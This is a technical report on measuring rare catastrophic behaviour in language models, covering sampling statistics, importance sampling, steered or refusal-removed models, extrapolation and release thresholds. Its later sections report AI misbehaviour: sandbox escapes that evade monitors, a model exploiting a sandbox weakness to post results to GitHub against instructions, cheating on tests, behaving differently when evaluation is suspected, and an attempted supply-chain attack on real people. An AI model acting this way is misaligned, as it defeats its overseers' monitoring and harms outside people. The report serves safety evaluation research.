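A tester who knows which queries can trigger a rare behaviour needs far fewer samples to see it. Suppose, as before, that only one type of query can trigger the catastrophe, that it makes up one interaction in 10,000, and that 1% of the responses to it are catastrophic. Sampling about 300 responses to that type of query would then give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. To work out p, the tester would also need to know how often users send such queries.

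### How much evidence a clean result carries

A confidence limit does not show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind about a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the model does harm at an unacceptable rate, p. Under the second, it does harm at half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is:

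[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p ÷ 2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p ÷ 2)

Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The ratio approaches 1 as harm becomes rarer. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If p is 1%, a clean run gives a ratio of 0.07, which is strong evidence for the safer hypothesis. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and if p is 0.01%, it is 0.97. For the catastrophic behaviour, even 10,000 clean trials give a ratio of 0.995.

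The table shows how many clean trials are needed for claims of different strength. The last column applies Kaur's formulas to a behaviour as rare as the invented catastrophe.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% | p = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 | 1.4 million |
| A model with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 | 3.0 million |
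| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 | 4.6 million |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 | 9.2 million |

The claim a developer needs depends on how bad it would be to release a model wrongly. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support every claim when p is 1%, only the first when p is 0.1%, and none when p is lower. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds for any behaviour rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

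Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are useless. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the higher rate, p, is above about 0.13%. When p is above about 0.27%, one failure favours the lower rate, because more failures would be expected at the higher one. For much rarer harms, one failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result hardly changes them.

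#### Correlated prompts

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial. In practice, benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation statistically to calculate exact limits.

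Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, leaves the number of trials unclear. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

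A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

#### Directed tests

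A test aimed at the behaviour can carry much more evidence per trial. If an attempt to elicit harm succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against an acceptable one, each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by:

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much when p is 0.1%.

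A high success rate alone is not enough. If the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Each campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because a skilled attacker bases each prompt on the replies to earlier ones.

To measure q₁, the tester needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the behaviour. Without one, a clean result from targeted prompts is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. The *AuditBench* models could serve as controls because they have planted behaviours, but that benchmark does not measure q₀. Kaur adds that if the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, the q₁ measured on the control will be too high.

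### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A clean trial shows only that one response was harmless. The query may still have a small chance of producing harm, and Jones and colleagues use these elicitation probabilities to forecast what will happen when users send far more queries than the tester has tried. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each of m test queries.
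2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the queries by score. A fraction 1 ÷ m of the queries score at least as high as the first, 2 ÷ m at least as high as the second, and so on.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its fraction.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

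The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of this type. They support the assumption by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, but the main evidence for it is that the forecasts often work.

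Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts the top 1% at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. On that line, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

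Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. They compared the method with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, whereas their method fits a line to the ten highest. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one harmful response in the whole deployment. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

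| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the remaining 28% must have been very far off. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal model did so in 72%.

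Most of these tests measured something narrower than harmful behaviour. To save computing time, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

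The models in the study, from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, are now old, and newer ones may not follow the same trend. The test and deployment queries also came from the same generator, so the study does not show what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the method beyond language models and fine-tunes agents so that their failures on a small set of tasks better predict their failures on a large one.

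### Sampling from a less safe model

The forecast depends on each query's elicitation probability, which can be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how common such small probabilities are in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled words in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

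To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling, the technique that Gutjahr applied to software tests. Gutjahr changed how often the tester chooses each input. Angell and colleagues keep the query the same and change the model that answers it. They create a less safe version by *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal state that pushes it towards harmful answers. Each harmful response from this version then contributes:

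probability under the original model ÷ probability under the steered model

The sum of these contributions, divided by the total number of responses, estimates the elicitation probability of the original model.

The estimate is right on average only if the steered model can produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending the steered model's word probabilities with the original's, or by switching to the original model after the first few words. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the steering strength and other settings. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm.

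In a comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples per query, importance sampling reached similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at estimating how often two models flattered users or invented facts. But the comparison of harm estimates left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful response. Estimates far below one in 10,000, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4, therefore have little direct support.

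Small changes in wording can also change the probability enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase it was 19%. A deployment probability must therefore average over the ways users might ask for the same thing. Using 30% of the paraphrases, the researchers reliably forecast the highest risk among the rest.

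#### When the less safe model fails differently

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if steering makes some kinds of failure common but leaves others rare. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million per response. The steered model fails in the first way in 10% of responses, but in the second way still only once in a million.

A sample of 1,000 steered responses would typically contain about 100 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.00001, and none of the second. The estimate would be one in a million, half the true total, and the sample would give no sign that anything was missing. About one such sample in 1,000 would also contain a failure of the second kind, whose weight of 1 would raise the estimate to about 0.001, roughly 500 times the true total.

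Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the less safe model. They adjust its weights to make the event more common, with a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from the original. The penalty grows when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. Training uses a smooth substitute for the event, so it does not require examples of the event itself. Angell and colleagues need such examples to choose their settings.

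Yang and colleagues also criticise earlier accuracy checks for relying on a handful of observed failures or on AI judges, so they tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For one type of event, the presence of particular tokens in the output, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was below one in 10 million, even with training included.

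The errors were still large. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. The test also used small models and events chosen because their probabilities were easy to verify, so it is stronger evidence about the statistics than about dangerous behaviour.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

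A tester can also measure the behaviour in several less safe models and extrapolate the trend to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, using Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

At each step of a response, the original model and its copy both score the possible next words. Pernice and Aranguri mix the two sets of scores and choose the next word from the result. A setting called α controls the mixture, from 0 for the copy alone to 1 for the original alone. They found that once the rate of harmful compliance is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises.

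Sampling starts near the original model and moves towards the copy, with ten responses at each setting of α, until at least half comply. It then moves back towards the original, with up to 100 responses per setting, and stops when none comply. A straight line through the logarithms of the compliance rates gives the estimate for the original model, at α = 1. For example, if the compliance rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate would be one in 100,000.

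They tested the method on harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100, measuring how well the estimates separated requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and did better than importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling drew directly from the copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. Separating the requests into two groups is also easier than estimating each probability accurately.

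Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. The method also needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common. Developers usually have earlier versions with less safety training, but outside testers may not.

#### Estimating the trend from one batch

Reichherzer and colleagues reduce the number of responses a judge must label. They start with a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, reverse the changes fine-tuning made to the word probabilities, and continue in the same direction until failures become common. In their main example, Qwen3-8B completes code that compares two secret passwords or tokens. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time could leak information about the secret.

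In this method, the tester first scans the path without labelling any responses, measuring how far the word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. This is usually enough to find a point where failures are common but the straight line still holds. The tester then labels a single batch of responses at that point. In one such batch, 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

That batch supplies the slope of the line as well as the failure rate. The tester can calculate from the word probabilities how quickly each failed response would become rarer along the path. The average over all the failures is the slope at that point, and the estimate for the target model is:

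log(target rate) = log(measured rate) − slope × distance to the target

Reichherzer and colleagues can also reweight the same failures by importance sampling. For 37 of 41 test targets, their method's estimate was within a factor of three of a separate direct measurement. They could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled responses. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation for short code that could fail in only one way. For longer code with several kinds of failure, extrapolation avoided the large errors that importance sampling sometimes produced.

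An estimate within a factor of three would make a risk-weighted score useful. With such an estimate of the invented catastrophe's probability, the risk-weighted coverage of the random sample would lie between 3% and 22%, compared with 0.03% to 91% after a clean test alone. But the one-in-a-million catastrophe is ten times rarer than the lowest rates in the study. The method also estimates failure rates for given prompts, so the tester would still have to find out how often users send those prompts.

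### Reaching a rare event in steps

When no less safe model is available, a tester may be able to approach a severe behaviour through milder ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method of this kind, RARETRAP, which needs no access to a model's internals. It defines a series of increasingly severe events, each of which contains the next, and multiplies the conditional probabilities:

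P(most severe event) = P(first event) × P(second event, given the first) × …

At each level, the method concentrates on the prompts and responses that have already reached it. If a tenth of these also reach the next level, six levels lead to a one-in-a-million event. The tester never has to estimate a probability below 10%, so each level might take thousands of samples instead of millions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from statistical physics, adaptive multilevel splitting. It is hard to apply directly because text is made of separate words and cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

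This approach works only if milder outcomes lead towards the severe one. Resource consumption, which the RARETRAP experiments measured, rises gradually, but Yang and colleagues point out that many important failures are yes-or-no events, such as an agent deleting important data. A score that stays at zero until the deletion happens cannot guide the search. The ideal score would give the chance of a later deletion at every step, but calculating it would require solving the original problem.

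### Estimates from a model's internals

Some behaviours might never appear in any test, even in a mild form. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks its input for signs of the current year and behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some news articles might not fool it, because a capable model could notice other inconsistencies. Someone who could read the model's internals might find the check without having to satisfy it.

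The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to use a model's weights to calculate the probability of rare outputs. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal conditions to hold at once, each of which holds 1% of the time. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1 ÷ 100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But the probability could be as high as 1% if all 20 conditions had the same cause.

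Importance sampling performed best in ARC's first tests on language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used transformers with one, two or four layers and inputs made of independently chosen tokens. The "catastrophe" was the model rating one particular token as the most likely to come next. The probability of this happening was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and they established the true value by running the model on an enormous number of inputs. Each method then estimated it using the computing power needed for roughly 100,000 runs.

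Their best method based on internals splits the model's final internal state for each sample into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real samples let it effectively check a million artificial ones. This works well if the two parts vary independently. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than two versions of importance sampling, which used gradients to find inputs likely to produce the token.

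ARC has since developed a method that is more efficient than sampling on simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical description of all possible inputs, including their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any input.

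The test on rare events used a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, and the event was a value in the final hidden layer exceeding a threshold. With the same computing power, ordinary sampling could draw 5,695 samples, so it was of little use for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The new method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

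These networks were untrained, so their internal values roughly follow a bell curve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from that curve much more important, and the current method does not track them. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained networks, while frontier language models have many billions of parameters.

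Even if the method worked on trained models, someone would still have to specify what counts as a catastrophe. The proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on a detector that examines each action a model suggests and flags large-scale harm. A sufficiently general detector could cover behaviours nobody had listed individually, but ARC does not yet know how to build one that reliably catches catastrophes and still lets a useful model pass.

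## Choosing a score for decisions about rare catastrophic behaviour

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know its *residual risk*, the harm to be expected from behaviours that nobody has found or fixed. Residual risk is an absolute amount, such as units of harm per interaction or catastrophes per year, while a coverage score is a share of a total. A model with a high coverage score can therefore have more residual risk than a model with a low one.

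### A share and an amount

In the invented repertoire, the behaviours seen in the random sample of 10,000 interactions account for 99.9% of deployment probability. The catastrophic behaviour is in the other 0.1%, and the developer should expect it about ten times in the next 10 million interactions.

Risk-weighted coverage is more relevant, but turning it into an amount takes two more figures:

residual risk = total expected harm × (1 − risk-weighted coverage × share of the found harm removed)

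The targeted search covers 90% of the model's expected harm, which is 1.109 units per interaction. Residual risk stays at 1.109 units if the developer does nothing and falls to 0.109 if the developer completely fixes what the search found. A second model with a total expected harm of 0.01 units would be safer than either version of the first, even if nobody had tested it and its coverage was 0%.

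A complete fix also removes the found behaviours from the model's repertoire. All the remaining harm then comes from behaviours nobody has found, so the fixed model's risk-weighted coverage is 0%, even though it does 90% less harm than before. A developer who had to keep the score high would have a reason to leave known problems in place.

A developer may guard against a behaviour with a monitor instead of fixing it, but the monitor can fail. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One experiment used a monitor with access to a model's actions but not its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for the most weakly protected simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2,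 tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

If a monitor missed 45% of the invented catastrophes, residual risk after the targeted search would be about 0.56 units, five times as high as after a complete fix. The real figure would depend on the behaviour, since the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

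Engineers who test driverless cars have the same difficulty. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that a car can pass through every scenario on a list and still have an unknown probability of crashing per mile. Coverage of the list records which situations the tests included but doesn't translate directly into an estimate of safety.

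### When use changes

Suppose again that only one type of query can trigger the catastrophic behaviour and that it makes up one interaction in 10,000. If a new product raises that share to one in 100, the catastrophe becomes 100 times as likely. The table shows how this change affects the three searches compared earlier, all of which were completed before the change.

| Search | By count, before and after | By probability, before and after | By harm, before and after |
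|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 10,000 | 10.7%, 10.7% | 99.9%, 99.9% | 8.9%, 0.1% |
| Diversity search | 59%, 59% | 50%, 50% | 5%, 0.06% |
| Targeted search | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.0005%, 0.01% | 90%, 99.9% |

Residual risk after the random sample rises from about 1 to about 100 units per interaction, even if the developer has fixed everything the sample revealed. Count-based coverage does not change because the repertoire is the same, and probability-weighted coverage barely changes because the catastrophe still accounts for only 0.01% of interactions.

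Risk-weighted coverage changes a lot, but only someone who knows about the catastrophe can calculate it. A tester who assumed every unseen behaviour had a severity of 10 would report about 90% both before and after.

Hilton's main reason for estimating tiny probabilities is that a failure too rare to matter under today's inputs can become much more likely when the inputs change.

What users send is certain to change somewhat. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools and seasonal habits among the causes. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the system prompt and other settings during those periods, so users did not cause all of this variation.

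### When the model notices the test

A behaviour's frequency in testing can also differ from its frequency in deployment because the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

Earlier models mentioned less often that they might be in a test, although the tests were different. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models research tasks that they could sabotage. When the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Such remarks are very rare in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of production conversations,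 compared with 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests.

Agents that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar production situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference. Giving a false purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from giving the true purpose.

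In a small experiment on a newer model, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a gap in the more worrying direction, with less cheating when the model was told it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task. The added sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

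Such gaps affect any score that uses measured frequencies. If the invented catastrophe were five times rarer in tests than in use, a tester who relied on the test rate would calculate the random sample's risk-weighted coverage as 32% instead of 8.9%. Count-based coverage is less sensitive because a behaviour counts as found even if it appears less often in tests than in use, but it is affected when the behaviour disappears from tests altogether. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of escaping detection, or might wait for another trigger.

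A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software the victims rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) found evidence of "motivated reasoning" by the model. It recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also express the belief that they are in a simulation when they are deployed.

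### The case for each score

#### Counting

The main advantage of scoring by count is that it doesn't depend on a forecast of use, though it seems the least suitable score for catastrophes because it gives them no extra weight. If a behaviour chosen at random from the repertoire became common, the chance that testers had already found it would equal the count-based coverage, which is 10.7% for the random sample and 59% for the diversity search. A tester who knew nothing about future use would therefore prefer the diversity search, even though its probability-weighted coverage is half that of the random sample.

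The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), whose author has spent decades verifying chips and driverless cars, describes a failure that scoring coverage by count might have prevented. OpenAI told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, but its benchmark task included instructions to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

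OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, covers such conflicts. Its public test suite had 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority. It had none for the clause that mattered here, on authority that users implicitly delegate to other material, and none for the clauses on confirming irreversible actions. Counting the clauses tested would have revealed these gaps, however rarely such conflicts arise. OpenAI says it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests, so the public suite may not show everything it checked.

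The blog proposes a coverage map that classifies each test by where the conflicting instruction came from, whether the action is reversible and how late in the task the conflict occurs. Developers can also use the map to check a fix. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The blog recommends also generating random new scenarios in the same cells of the map, because a model may learn to handle the known cases without improving on similar ones.

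The objection is that behaviours do not become common at random, because attackers look for the harmful ones. The number of behaviours also depends on how the tester divides them. Zhao and colleagues report the same doubt about driverless cars, where testers must divide continuous quantities such as speed into arbitrary ranges. A map based on a written specification at least makes the divisions public, and including reversibility separates some severe actions from mild ones. The blog concedes that a map does not help against a model that tries to defeat the testing.

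#### Weighting by probability

Probability-weighted coverage has the best supporting evidence. A developer can forecast frequencies before release and check them afterwards. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. They estimate that a perfect copy of the production environment would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

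This accuracy applies to behaviours common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias, as Gutjahr did for software. They add that even this would miss a failure that depends on a new ability or tool not used in the old conversations.

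OpenAI therefore says that simulated deployment represents only risks above a certain frequency in current traffic. Traditional tests can target much rarer behaviours, but only those that have happened before or that somebody has predicted.

#### Weighting by harm

Only risk-weighted coverage distinguishes a search that missed a catastrophic behaviour from one that missed an equally rare but minor one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for basing safety thresholds for misuse, where an AI system helps a person cause harm, on expected harm. The thresholds are meant to allow comparisons between companies and, eventually, enforcement. The method divides a risk into scenarios, separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur without it, and uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate each scenario's parameters.

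Scoring by harm relies on severity figures, which are weak for catastrophes and can be adjusted by a developer who needs a particular result. But any release decision already involves a judgement about severity, and publishing the figure lets others dispute it. That is a good reason to estimate expected harm, but a weaker reason to express the result as a percentage, because the percentage also depends on the total harm of behaviours nobody has found. A developer who can estimate that total has an estimate of residual risk and no longer needs the percentage.

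### How much evidence a release needs

A release decision can go wrong in two ways, by releasing an unsafe model or by delaying an acceptable one. Kaur uses the relative cost of these mistakes to work out how strong the evidence must be. Let L, the *loss ratio*, be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Release has the lower expected cost when:

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(acceptable)

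Dividing both sides by L × P(acceptable) shows that the odds of the model being unsafe must be at most 1 ÷ L. Those odds are the prior odds, held before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. The evidence is therefore strong enough if:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

The table shows how many times lower the tests must make the odds before release is justified.

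| Prior odds that the model is unsafe | L = 100 | L = 10,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 to 100 | No more evidence needed | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 to 10,000 | No more evidence needed | No more evidence needed | 100 |

The rule weighs a test result by how much more likely it would be if the model were acceptable than if it were not, and does not use coverage. A clean random sample of 10,000 interactions lowers the odds that the hypothetical catastrophe exists by only 1%, even though the sample's probability-weighted coverage is 99.9%.

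The rule is also less sensitive than risk-weighted coverage to errors in severity. Kaur compares an unacceptable rate, here one in a million, with half that rate. Lowering the odds of the unacceptable rate against the lower one by a factor of 100 takes about 9.2 million clean trials, and lowering them by a factor of a million takes about 27.6 million. Stakes 10,000 times as high therefore require only three times as many trials. If the unacceptable rate were one in ten million, however, the tester would need ten times as many trials.

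Directed tests can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. If each failed red-teaming campaign divides the odds by nine, as in Kaur's earlier illustration, three independent failures divide them by 729 and seven divide them by more than a million.

The prior odds are the most subjective part of the rule. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 may see no need for any test, while someone who starts with even odds would demand millions of trials. Zhao and colleagues describe *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from reliability engineering that doesn't require a single prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with it, and uses the most pessimistic result. If experts agreed only that the odds lay between those two figures, the developer would have to meet the standard in the top row of the table.

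### Severity classes with separate limits

A practical compromise is to sort behaviours into severity classes and put a separate limit on the probability of the catastrophic class. The tester then only has to decide whether an outcome is catastrophic, without estimating whether it is a thousand or a million times as bad as a mild one.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act offer a possible boundary for what counts as catastrophic. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

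The report for the random sample from the invented repertoire might look like this. The last column gives the highest probability consistent with the sample at 95% confidence.

| Severity class | Behaviours found | Share of the sample | Upper limit on the probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (severity 1) | 99 | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Moderate (severity 10) | 10 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Catastrophic (severity 1,000,000) | 0 | 0% | 0.03% |

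The limit in the last row is far too high to justify a release.

The limit covers the whole class. If the tester had named ten catastrophic behaviours and calculated a separate limit for each, every limit would be 0.03% and the sum would be 0.3%. One judge that detects any catastrophic outcome gives a limit of 0.03% for all of them together, including behaviours nobody has named, provided the judge would classify their results as catastrophic.

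#### From tests to deployment

Kaur shows that a clean test result puts no limit on harm in deployment unless we assume some link between the tests and deployment. All the harm could come from queries that users send constantly but the test almost never includes.

If no query is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the probability of harm in deployment is at most k times the probability in the test. For example, if 3 million clean trials limit the probability of the catastrophic class in the test to one in a million, and k is 100, the limit for deployment is one in 10,000. This allows for the change in use described earlier, but nobody can prove a value of k for future use. Publishing the assumed value would at least show how large a change in use the safety claim allows for.

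#### Precedents

Nuclear regulation sets absolute limits of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits apply to the probability of a specific harm over a set period and do not depend on the share of possible faults that engineers have examined.

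How strict a probability limit is depends on its unit. One in a million per plant-year is strict, but for a service handling a billion interactions a day, one in a million per interaction would allow a thousand catastrophes a day. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a year below 1%, that service would need a probability below about one in 37 trillion per interaction. Showing this with 95% confidence by random sampling alone would take 300 years of traffic without a catastrophe.

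Driverless-car developers have responded to a milder version of this problem by testing dangerous scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues argue that neither approach is always better. They propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. Scenario tests can contribute to this estimate if the tester knows how often each type of scenario occurs and how conditions vary within it. Someone testing an AI system could likewise combine targeted tests with usage data, but would need to know how often users send each kind of dangerous query.

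*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that AI companies usually set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and use them as a proxy for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's framework 0% on whether its risk tolerance was fully quantitative. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk.

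#### Using the other scores

The catastrophic limit gives little information about ordinary reliability or which kinds of behaviour testers have neglected, so probability-weighted and count-based coverage are still useful alongside it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as separate sources of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

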